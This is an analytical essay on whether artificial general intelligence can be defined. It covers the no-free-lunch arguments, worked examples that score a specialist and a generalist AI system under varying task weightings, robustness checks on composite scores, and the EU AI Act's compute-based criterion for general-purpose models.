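LeCun had given the counting argument years earlier in an interview with Lex Fridman, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either active or inactive, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A rule for recognising something, such as a face, gives a yes or no for every pattern. The same counting that gave 256 labellings for bowls of oatmeal with three features gives 2^(2^1,000,000) rules here. (In the interview LeCun gave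 it as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.)

He is right that a brain can represent only a tiny share of these rules. If a complete description of a brain takes 10¹⁶ bits, there are at most 2^(10¹⁶) different brains. The exponent in that number has 17 digits, while the exponent in the number of rules has 301,030.

But this is equally true of every physical object. Storing an arbitrary rule takes one bit for each pattern, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer made from all of them would cover almost none of the rules. By this measure, a person, an octopus and a pocket calculator are about equally narrow, so the measure is useless for classifying anything.

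The counting argument is also circular. It gives "is there a face?" the same weight as every other rule among the 2^(2^1,000,000), including those that label patterns haphazardly. This is the uniform distribution again, and the two sides disagree about whether intelligence should be judged by it. Almost none of these rules could ever be set as a task, because stating a typical one would take more bits than the universe could hold.

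Most of the enormous number of possible rules comes from patterns that nobody will ever see. A person who saw ten new images a second for 80 years would see about 25 billion. Rules that agree on all of those images are equivalent for that person, which leaves 2^(25 billion) rules that differ in practice. A memory of 10¹⁶ bits could store the answers under any one of them, so the supposed gap between the number of rules and the size of the brain disappears. Storing answers isn't learning, though, and the person would still need an inductive bias to deal with the next image.

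LeCun has a better argument in the same interview. He imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently scrambles the order of the fibres, and he thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in an image are related. The device would send neighbouring points to distant parts of the cortex. This is a thought experiment, but it is plausible, and it doesn't depend on counting random rules. The scrambled task is ordinary vision plus a list of which fibre goes where, and that list would fit in under 2.5 megabytes.

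The example makes a good case that the visual cortex is specialised, but a weaker case that people are, because they have other ways of solving problems. An engineer could record the scrambled signals, write a program to find which fibres tend to be active together, and probably reconstruct the image. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, makes the related point that people with computers are closer to general intelligences than people on their own. The same reply applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' example of echolocation, because people who can't echolocate have built sonar.

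LeCun also suggests that there may be structure we can't perceive. We describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the detailed motion of its molecules as heat. That motion might contain strong patterns that our minds aren't equipped to notice. He could be right, and this is a good reason to doubt that any human-made list of tasks is complete. But an assessor can't do much about it until someone finds such a pattern and a use for it.

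### What a Turing machine can do in principle

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is false. If a brain or a foundation model is approximately a Turing machine, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it will never learn to predict, however much time, memory and data it has.

One weaker version of the claim is that a Turing machine can carry out any computation if someone supplies the program. This is true, but learning usually means working out the right program from examples, which is different from following one.

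The other applies to sequences whose programs compute each digit within some fixed time limit. A learner can eventually predict any of these sequences by trying programs in order of length and dropping each one that makes a mistake. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Being able to compute anything in principle is also too common to make a system general. With enough extra memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run the same calculations as a modern chat assistant. Nobody would have called it a general intelligence, because the assistant's program did not exist yet.

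Even with the right program, speed matters. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before each move. Carlsen could follow the same instructions with pencil and paper, but if each position took him a minute, he would need 19 years to make his first move. Hassabis is right that a person could in principle play like a computer, but as LeCun points out, the person would run out of time.

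Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete (able to run any program), finite memory, time and attention restrict us to a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. They are right about the limits, but calling the sliver tiny again means counting all problems equally. An assessor testing a system over a few weeks should not credit it with what it could compute given unlimited time, or penalize it for failing on random problems.

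### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that uses a finite amount of energy to learn a finite set of tasks will do better than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task shrinks towards zero.

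The energy argument may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem would hold even for learners with unlimited energy, and it gives no reason to think that a learner with more energy does better on average. The energy argument needs two further assumptions.

The argument that general intelligence is impossible assumes that the system learns each task separately. Suppose that learning any one of ten tasks from scratch takes 100 units of energy, but 90 of those go to learning something that all ten share. Learning all ten then takes 190 units instead of 1,000. In the extreme case, one short program for addition solves infinitely many problems.

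The argument also assumes that a system splits its energy roughly equally among tasks. A system could instead spend half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, and the first task would still get half however long the list became. Infinitely many tasks can't be weighted equally, because equal weights could not sum to one.

The same objection applies to the paper's further argument that planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, so broad generality probably requires a lot of computation. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by accepting only certain kinds of problem, but a general system given the same delivery problems as a specialist gets the same easy cases.

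Whether breadth reduces performance in practice is an empirical question, and the paper has some evidence that it does. Goldfeder and colleagues cite work on negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another, and point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. They predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not beat a protein specialist at protein folding, unless it develops specialised parts internally. That exception makes the prediction hard to test, since one could explain almost any success by saying that the system had developed such parts. Internal specialisation also matters little to whether a system counts as general, because a system with a good protein module and a good laundry module is still one system that does both.

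The protein results from November 2026 fit the prediction only in part. OpenAI's general-purpose models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task closest to the paper's example. But oaoage reports a success rate of 18.9% in designing proteins with a specified overall fold, against 17.1% for the specialised model Proteina. The general models did better than specialised ones at some of the other tasks and worse at others.

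None of these comparisons gave both kinds of system the same budget, so Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a specialist trained with as much computing power as GPT-6 would always win. They may well be right, but an assessor has to classify the systems that exist.

### The rejected definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject all seven definitions in their table, four as inconsistent, two as infeasible and one as impossible to assess.

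The table includes the definition "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" twice. It is marked as inconsistent in the row that cites a 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues, and as impossible to assess in the row that cites OpenAI. These verdicts don't contradict each other because, according to a note, some definitions fail in several ways and the table gives only one. But the repetition means that the table covers six definitions, and that the choice of which failure to report was somewhat arbitrary.

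A more serious problem is that requiring both feasibility and consistency excludes almost every definition. If a definition covers all computable tasks, Goldfeder and colleagues call it infeasible. If it covers fewer, they say it isn't truly general and call it inconsistent. For example, they reject a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult because human cognition isn't general "in any meaningful way".

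The argument works only if "general" means "covering every possible task", and the word rarely means that elsewhere. Doctors who treat a wide range of illnesses are called general practitioners even though they refer some patients to specialists. Majumdar agrees that general learning can't be defined independently of a task distribution, but on that view the remedy is to state the distribution, which the phrase "most economically valuable work" partly does.

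Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition too quickly, calling it infeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in every computable environment. But Legg–Hutter intelligence is a weighted average whose weights have a finite sum, so a finite number of environments carries all but an arbitrarily small share of the weight. A system could therefore score close to the maximum while failing in infinitely many environments. The real difficulties are that nobody can compute the score and that it depends on the reference machine.

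Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they object to circular reasoning. Some people define generality as the range of things humans do, then cite humans as proof that generality is possible. Humans meet that definition automatically, as any species would if generality were defined by the things it does.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". The measure of progress is how quickly the system acquires new skills.

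A test of how fast a system learns something unfamiliar is less vulnerable to memorised answers than a fixed benchmark. It also distinguishes a system that can learn a new job in a day from one that needs a year of retraining, which matters for predicting what the system will do next.

But SAI still depends on how tasks are weighted. Goldfeder and colleagues say they included utility to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, and that they haven't yet defined it precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates but leave the choice to other work, saying it is largely orthogonal to their argument. For an assessor, how to define utility is the central question, because deciding which tasks have utility, or are "important" in the abstract's wording, means giving some tasks weight and others none. They rejected the definition based on economically valuable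 work because it makes the same kind of restriction.

Measuring how fast a system adapts also requires weighting the tasks. Suppose system A learns a new language in one hour and a new kind of protein problem in 100, while system B takes ten hours for either. With equal weights, A averages 50.5 hours and B averages ten, so B adapts faster. If languages get 95% of the weight, A's average falls to about six hours and A adapts faster. The meta-no-free-lunch result also applies to speed of adaptation. If all possible series of tasks counted equally, experience with earlier tasks would not help a system with later ones.

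Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on performance need an endless supply of benchmarks, whereas learning speed is a clear metric. But the list of skills a system might learn is also endless, so either kind of test has to use a sample.

The requirement that SAI exceed humans at any task they can do is also too strong as written. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better. The definition presumably means "match or exceed" in such cases.

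Speed of learning is only part of what matters when classifying an AI system under a law. The protein predictor's parameters are fixed after training, so it cannot adapt, but it can still be extremely useful or dangerous. A chat assistant that already does forty jobs well is broad no matter how long it took to learn them.

### Whether the argument rules out human intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to any procedure that turns data into predictions, including human brains. If the theorems ruled out general intelligence, they would rule it out for people too. Yet people run hospitals, prove theorems and design aircraft, and by AGI most people mean a machine that could do all of that.

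François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, raised this objection in 2017, citing the theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that some ways of learning are plainly more general than others in a world with patterns. Unlike octopuses, people can work on the Moon. Natural selection never prepared them for it, but the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to guide them. This also partly answers the charge of circularity, because nobody had the Moon in mind when human abilities evolved.

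MIRI's simplest case compares three ways of predicting coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). A third always gives heads 50%. Their expected log loss over 1,000 flips, where lower is better, shows how much worse a predictor does because it can handle a wider range of coins.

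| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 841 bits | 1,789 bits | 1,172 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 846 bits | 371 bits | 1,004 bits |
| Always 50% | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

With a fair coin, all sequences of flips are equally likely, so the last column is also the average over every possible sequence. Laplace's rule is four bits worse there than always saying 50%, but it is 154 bits better on one biased coin and 629 bits better on the other. It is also nearly as good as the first predictor on the one coin that suits that predictor. Someone would have to give fair coins almost all the weight to prefer always saying 50%.

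The ranking still depends on a judgement about which coins matter, and MIRI accepts this, describing the order from less to more general as informal. But nearly everyone would share that judgement. Comparing a chat assistant with a protein predictor is harder, because each is much better than the other at some tasks.

LeCun's best reply is to accept that people aren't general either, as Goldfeder and colleagues do. They add that humanity is still quite useful, so an AI doesn't need to be general to be powerful. This reply is consistent, but it makes the conclusion sound much less important. If people do everything they do without being general, a machine could do all of it, and more, without being general either, which leaves only an objection to the word "general". LeCun's doubts about whether today's language models will get that far are separate, and the paper bases them on other grounds,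 such as errors that build up as a model generates longer outputs.

An argument that human-level intelligence is possible for people but not for machines must treat the two differently. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) does this by arguing that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If correct, this would count against machines that are competent across the human range, which the no-free-lunch theorems do not. But it assumes that building such a machine requires an adequate model of those systems. Engineers trained GPT-6 without a mathematical theory of how a human biologist thinks, so this assumption needs its own defence.

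The essay also argues that recent audits of methodology seriously undermine the evidence from benchmarks. Benchmark scores can mislead, especially when a system has seen the answers, but this problem doesn't affect all the evidence. About 11% of the small proteins that GPT-6.2 helped design attached to their targets in a laboratory, and a model can't get that result by remembering benchmark answers.

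A more modest worry is that broad competence is possible but very hard to achieve. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* distinguishes this worry from the theorems about all environments, and asks whether the blind spots of people and institutions result from a general difficulty in extending intelligence to new domains. Theorems about averages can't answer that question, but an assessor can get some evidence about a particular system by giving it tasks unlike those in its training and measuring how far its performance falls.

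## Scoring a specialist and a generalist under different task distributions

The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle whether a system is general, so an assessor has to score it on a list of tasks. Simple arithmetic is enough to check whether the conclusion holds across all admissible task distributions.

### The procedure

An assessor can work through six steps.

1. List the tasks, with a rule for scoring each one from 0 to 1.
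2. Give each task a weight, and state which other weightings would also be reasonable.
3. Set a pass mark, the generality score at which a system counts as general.
4. Fix the resource budget, including any outside tools that the system may use.
5. Test the system and calculate its generality score.
6. Vary the weights and see whether the verdict changes.

The assessor should finish the first four steps before testing starts, because someone who already knows the scores can often find weights or a pass mark that will produce the verdict they want.

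In the notation of Majumdar, μ(τ) is the weight of task τ, and Π(τ, A; B) is the score that system A gets on that task with resource budget B. For a finite list of tasks, the generality score is

𝒢_μ(A; B) = Σ μ(τ) Π(τ, A; B),

where the sum covers every task on the list. Changing the tasks, the weights, the scoring rule or the budget gives a different quantity, so anyone who reports a generality score should state all four.

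### A worked example

An assessor tests two invented systems on five tasks, with a pass mark of 0.5. P is a specialist that predicts protein structures, and G is a generalist.

| Task | P | G |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Chess | 0 | 0.30 |
| Translation | 0 | 0.90 |
| Coding | 0 | 0.85 |
| Planning | 0 | 0.70 |

If each task has a weight of 0.2, P scores 0.19 and G scores 0.63, so P counts as narrow and G as general. If protein structure has a weight of 0.8 and each other task has 0.05, P scores 0.76 and G scores 0.46, so the labels switch.

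The arithmetic behind the second verdict is correct, but the verdict sounds absurd because P can do only one of the five tasks. The absurdity comes from counting protein structure sixteen times as much as any other task. A protein laboratory might sensibly use those weights to decide which system to buy, but it would be a mistake to use them to decide whether P is general.

Suppose protein structure has weight w and the other four tasks share the rest equally. P then scores 0.95w. G averages 0.6875 on the other four tasks, so it scores 0.40w + 0.6875(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w is 5/9, or about 56%, and P scores higher than G only when w is above that.

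The label "general" changes at different task weights from the ranking. P reaches the pass mark when protein structure has about 53% of the weight, and G drops below it at about 65%. Between those weights, both systems count as general. An assessor therefore has to check separately whether a system is general and whether it is more general than another.

### Verdicts over an admissible set

A weight of exactly 0.2 is hard to defend, but the parties may be able to agree on limits. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, use this approach to test the Human Development Index, which combines countries' results in health, education and income. They assume that people can agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, then check whether a comparison holds for every weighting within those limits. The same kind of limits can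 define the admissible set for an AI system.

If the parties agree that no task may have more than 30% of the weight, P can score at most 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. G scores lowest when its worst task gets as much weight as the cap allows, then its next worst, and so on until the weights sum to one. This puts 30% each on chess, protein structure and planning, and 10% on coding. G then scores 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.21 + 0.085 = 0.505, which is just above the pass mark.

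P is therefore narrow and G is general under every weighting in the admissible set. These verdicts still depend on the five tasks, the pass mark and the cap, but two people who accept those choices will reach the same verdicts even if they choose different admissible weights.

| Largest weight allowed on one task | P's possible scores | G's possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 to 0.285 | 0.505 to 0.775 |
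| 40% | 0 to 0.38 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| No limit | 0 to 0.95 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

With a cap of 40%, P is still narrow under every weighting, but whether G counts as general depends on the weighting. G scores only 0.42 if chess and protein structure each have 40% of the weight and planning has the rest. But G scores higher than P under every admissible weighting, so the assessor can record that G is the more general system without deciding whether to call it general.

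A minimum weight can also help. G's score falls so far because a 40% cap allows weightings that give translation and coding no weight. If every task must also have at least 12% of the weight, G can't score below 0.51, and its label is again the same under every allowed weighting.

An assessor can compare two systems by checking only the corners of the admissible set of weightings, because the difference between their scores is linear in the weights and so is smallest at a corner. Seth and McGillivray show how to find these corners. With five tasks and a 30% cap, they are the 20 ways of assigning the weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to the tasks. If one system is ahead at all 20, it is ahead everywhere in the set.

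Uncertainty in the test scores can also leave the label in doubt. With the 30% cap, G's lowest score is only 0.005 above the pass mark. If its true chess score were 0.28 instead of 0.30, that lowest score would be 0.499 and the label would no longer be stable. A chess score based on 100 games, each won or lost, has a standard error of about 0.046, so 100 games are far too few to distinguish 0.28 from 0.30. The assessor could arrange more games or record the label as unsettled.

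Reweighting a real benchmark can also leave some results stable and change others. *HandWorldBench* (2026) tests AI models that simulate how scenes involving hands will change. Its developers recalculated the results with the weight of each of its six categories anywhere between 1/12 and 1/4. The leading model stayed in first place and no model moved by more than three places, but several comparisons in the middle of the ranking depended on the weights. In one comparison, the smallest margin was 2.40 points when each weight could differ from an equal share by up to 25%. When the weights could differ by up to 50%, the smallest margin fell to 0.98 points, and its sampling uncertainty range included zero.

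With only three groups of tasks, a picture can replace much of the calculation. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) draws every possible weighting of three kinds of image task as a point in a triangle, and colours each point by which model wins. This helps someone who cares most about one kind of task but can't justify a precise weight such as 0.7. If all the weightings they consider reasonable have the same colour, the same model wins under each of them, so they don't need to choose a precise weight.

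An assessor might also want to know what share of the admissible set supports a verdict. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, measure a ranking's stability as the share of acceptable weightings that produce it or one close to it. In a similar calculation for P and G that counts all sets of five weights summing to one equally, G scores higher than P in about 96% of the sets. G counts as general in about 89% of them, and P in about 5%.

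These percentages are a useful description, but they aren't the probability that a verdict is correct. They treat all weightings as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticised the same assumption in Wolpert's averaging over weightings of tasks. Chen and Jagadish themselves warn that a highly stable ranking is not necessarily the most appropriate. P is general under 5% of all weightings, but a laboratory that works only on proteins might have good reasons to use one of them when choosing a system.

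### Comparisons that hold under every weighting

Some comparisons need no admissible set of weightings, because a system that scores at least as high as another on every task can't lose under any weighting. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove the converse, that a system that scores lower on even one task loses under the weighting that puts all the weight on that task.

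P and G don't fit this pattern, because P is better at protein structure and G is better at the rest. Suppose the resource budget lets G use P as a tool, and G passes every protein question to it. The combined system scores 0.95 on protein structure and matches G on the other tasks, so neither P nor G alone can beat it under any weighting. With a 40% cap, its lowest possible score is 0.57. Access to one tool has determined a label that was previously undecided, so the assessor has to fix the budget in advance.

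The size of a lead under one weighting is a poor guide to whether it will hold under others. In Foster and colleagues' data for the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada, both by 0.006. Australia was ahead of Sweden in all three components, so its lead holds under every weighting. But Ireland was behind Canada in health, so giving health more weight can reverse their order.

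To measure stability between these extremes, Foster and colleagues keep part of the weight in its original proportions and let the rest go anywhere. They then find the largest share that can go anywhere without reversing the comparison. This share is

lead at the original weights / (lead at the original weights + largest possible deficit).

For G against P, the lead at equal weights is 0.63 − 0.19 = 0.44. The largest possible deficit, with all the weight on protein structure, is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The result is 0.44/(0.44 + 0.55) = 4/9. This agrees with the flip point found earlier, because if 4/9 of the weight goes to protein structure and the remaining 5/9 is spread evenly over all five tasks, protein structure has 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 of the total.

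The figure is only about 14% for Ireland's lead over Canada, but across all 177 countries, about 70% of comparisons hold under every weighting. Comparisons between AI systems may be less stable if they involve specialists, since a specialist is by design ahead on a few tasks and behind on most others.

A comparison that holds on every task also holds however the assessor converts results to a scale from 0 to 1, as long as better results still get higher scores. Average scores can change with the conversion. Suppose G's chess score of 0.30 is the share of games it wins, and it draws another half. If the assessor counts a draw as half a win, the chess score becomes 0.55. G's lowest score with a 40% cap then rises from 0.42 to 0.52, which settles its label, just as tightening the limits on the weights would.

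*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why equal weights don't avoid this problem. Scoring law and mathematics from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 in law equivalent to a gain of 0.05 in mathematics. Tasks with more widely spread scores can also influence a ranking more, even if the weights are equal. If every system scores between 0.80 and 0.82 on translation but their chess scores range from 0 to 1, an equally weighted average will rank them mostly by chess.

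### Majumdar's theorems on relativity and fragility

Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence by nine conditions, all of them relative to a list of tasks, a task distribution, a way of measuring performance and a budget. The one closest to the everyday meaning of "general" is breadth. A system is broad if the tasks on which it scores at least θ have at least 1 − δ of the total weight:

μ({τ : Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ}) ≥ 1 − δ.

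Here δ is the share of the weight on which the system may fail. The other conditions include learning new tasks quickly and obeying constraints.

Breadth is a different test from the average score. With equal weights and θ at 0.5, G succeeds at translation, coding and planning, which together have 60% of the weight, so it passes the breadth test only if δ is at least 40%. An assessor who allows failures on just 5% of the weight would not call G broad, despite its average of 0.63.

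The relativity theorem states that a system can satisfy the definition under one task distribution and fail it under another, even if nothing else changes. Majumdar proves this with one task that a system does well and another that it does badly. Each distribution puts all its weight on one of these tasks, and the thresholds are set between the two scores. For G, the tasks could be translation and chess.

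This shows that verdicts can depend on the weights. But putting all the weight on one task is a strange way to test generality, and the parties to a classification would probably exclude such weightings. Seth and McGillivray exclude them from their own tests because, they argue, an index meant to combine several components shouldn't depend on only one. The theorem doesn't show that a verdict will change within a reasonable admissible set, and the verdicts on P and G don't change with a 30% cap.

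Majumdar's framework allows this kind of stable verdict because a claim about generality can cover a clearly defined class of task distributions instead of a single one. For example, a speaker can claim that G is general under every weighting that gives no task more than 30%, provided that the speaker also states the tasks, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the budget.

Requiring a system to pass under every possible weighting would be too strict for most purposes. Majumdar proves that a system's lowest generality score over all weightings is its score on its worst task, which for G is 0.30. This requirement is therefore the same as requiring the system to pass every task on the list, which can be checked without weights.

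The fragility theorem is about small changes in the task weights. The size of a change is measured by total variation distance, which is the share of the total weight that has to move from some tasks to others. According to the paper's abstract, "arbitrarily small perturbations of the task distribution" can overturn a claim that a system is general.

The theorem itself is weaker. It assumes that the system fails at least one task. Moving a share η of the weight to that task then makes the system fail the breadth condition, provided that η is larger than δ. The proof therefore doesn't cover arbitrarily small changes.

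Suppose the definition of a broad system allows failures on tasks carrying up to δ = 5% of the weight, and a system fails on tasks carrying 2%. The system stops counting as broad only if more than 3 percentage points of weight move from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. In general, this margin is δ minus the weight of the tasks the system currently fails.

Majumdar's stronger claim is true only at the threshold. If the system fails on exactly 5% of the weight, moving any more weight to a failed task overturns the verdict. With equal weights and δ at 40%, G is at the threshold, and moving any weight from planning to chess makes it fail. If δ is 50%, more than 10 percentage points have to move before G fails.

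The weights can also change somewhat before either system's classification by average score does. Starting from equal weights, G's score falls fastest when weight moves from translation, its best task, to chess, its worst. Moving all 20 of translation's points lowers the score to 0.51, and moving about 2 more from coding lowers it to 0.50, so G stays general if less than about 22 points move. Making P general would require moving about 33 points to protein structure.

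Majumdar also argues that no computer program could examine the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it satisfies the definition. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a result about the behaviour of programs that may run forever. But the theorem doesn't prevent an assessor from running a system on a finite list of tasks, with a time limit, and recording its scores. This may take a lot of computing, and a system that makes random choices will need repeated tests.

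### How the calculation can mislead

A common mistake is to leave the weights unstated. A plain average gives every listed task the same weight, whether or not the person reporting it intended that. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tried 10,000 random weightings of the scores of 4,576 language models on the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model changed in 38% of cases, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark, so it would have been a poor choice for a reader who wanted a model for mathematics.

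Splitting one task into many also changes the weights. If the list had ten protein tasks with the same scores and every task counted equally, proteins would have 71% of the weight, so P would count as general and G as narrow. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) addresses this problem.

Averages can also hide complete failures. P scores 0.76 under the protein-heavy weighting despite getting zero on four of the five tasks. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, suggests using other averages that penalise weak results more heavily. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and it penalises weak results even more.

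| Summary of the five scores, equally weighted | P | G |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.58 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.52 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.30 |

G passes with all three kinds of average, which is some evidence that its general label doesn't depend on a few excellent results.

Fourati recalculated the overall score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, from an earlier assessment of ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-5 scored 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. The last two scores are low largely because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. The 16% is somewhat arbitrary, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a very small number. A number a million times smaller would have given about 4%.

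These stricter averages make the choice of tasks even more important. A system with perfect scores on a hundred tasks gets a geometric mean of zero if someone adds one task it can't do at all. This would be reasonable if the extra task were essential, but not if it were an obscure board game.

A simpler remedy is to report the individual scores next to the average, and to set a separate minimum for any task where failure is unacceptable. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that uses AI for research, where good results in quantitative work don't make up for a citation that nobody can trace. Adjusting the weights can't fully solve this problem, because under any positive weights a higher score on one task can offset a lower score on another, within the range of the scale.

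The pass mark is open to abuse if someone sets it after seeing the scores. With equal weights, a mark of 0.15 makes both P and G general, and a mark of 0.65 makes both narrow. A developer who wants to avoid the rules for general systems could argue for 0.65 once it knows G scored 0.63, and could probably find a respectable reason for it. Someone could also choose the tasks after seeing the scores, and Reynolds warns against redrawing the target around the cases a system happened to pass.

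The assessor can prevent much of this by publishing the pass mark and decision rule before testing, or by giving them to a trusted third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators which thresholds and decision rules they set in advance and which departures from the plan they allowed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks them to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For example, the assessor could state beforehand that G will count as general only if its lowest score with a 30% cap is at least 0.5. A score of 0.505 would then pass narrowly, and 0.495 would fail even if there later seemed to be good arguments for a lower mark.

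## How laws and benchmarks choose the tasks today

People who classify AI systems often start from a law or a published benchmark instead of their own list of tasks. Whoever wrote it has already chosen the tasks and weights, perhaps without stating them. Readers can usually infer a test's tasks and weights from what its rules leave out and how they combine the scores.

### The EU's legal definition

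Under Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, a "general-purpose AI model" must show "significant generality" and be able to do a "wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Companies that provide such models must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

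The definition contains almost nothing an assessor could calculate with. It doesn't list or weight tasks, set a pass mark for "competently", or specify how many tasks make a wide range. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that "significant generality" also remains undefined.

Companies can find the official interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission considers a precise list of tasks infeasible because general-purpose models have such varied abilities and uses. It uses an indicative criterion with two parts instead:

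- the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train the model; and
- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many companies have to apply them. Computing power combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion reaches it after about 1.7 trillion. The Commission bases its choice of output types on the argument that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

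The European Commission did not base the threshold on a measurement of how many tasks models can do. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes eight reference models, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the draft threshold as 10²² FLOP, ten times lower than the current one. The Commission says it raised the threshold because several of the smaller models in the draft came from academic or non-profit groups that trained them only for research, and so did not represent the models that the law should cover. That may be a sensible reason for a regulator, but it concerns who trained the models and why, not how general they are.

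The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes that the law firm Mayer Brown lists in *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not change this definition. They mostly postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and they also ban apps that create sexual images of people without consent. In July 2026 the firm still gave the threshold as 10²³.

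### Where the criterion goes wrong

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails it can still be general-purpose if it competently does a wide range of tasks. The guidelines give ten examples, in which all the models took 10²⁴ FLOP to train except the second, which took 10²².

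| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text but can't do a wide range of tasks | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | Yes | No |
| Generates music and lyrics from text | Yes | No |
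| Generates sound effects | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

The criterion and the final answer disagree in six of the ten cases. The Commission presumably chose the examples to show where exceptions apply, so this isn't an error rate. In all six, the criterion mistakenly treats a narrow model as general. The Commission gives no example of the criterion treating a general model as narrow, but this could happen with a model that controls a robot well enough to cook, clean and repair furniture and produces no language, images or video. Such a model would fail the criterion however much computing power went into its training, and somebody would have to argue for an exception.

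One of the examples also doesn't quite fit the criterion as written. The criterion mentions only images generated from text, but a model that increases an image's resolution starts from an image. The Commission still treats the model as meeting the criterion because it generates images. This doesn't change the result, since the model is too narrow anyway.

The last column of the table depends on counting tasks, which the Commission hoped to avoid. The Commission treats transcribing speech as a narrow set of tasks, but someone else could count medical dictation, court hearings and television subtitles separately in each of fifty languages and get 150 tasks. Similarly, a model that could play hundreds of different video games would have a wide range by some standards. Whether a model counts as general depends on how finely one divides the tasks, just as P looked general once the protein tasks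 were split up.

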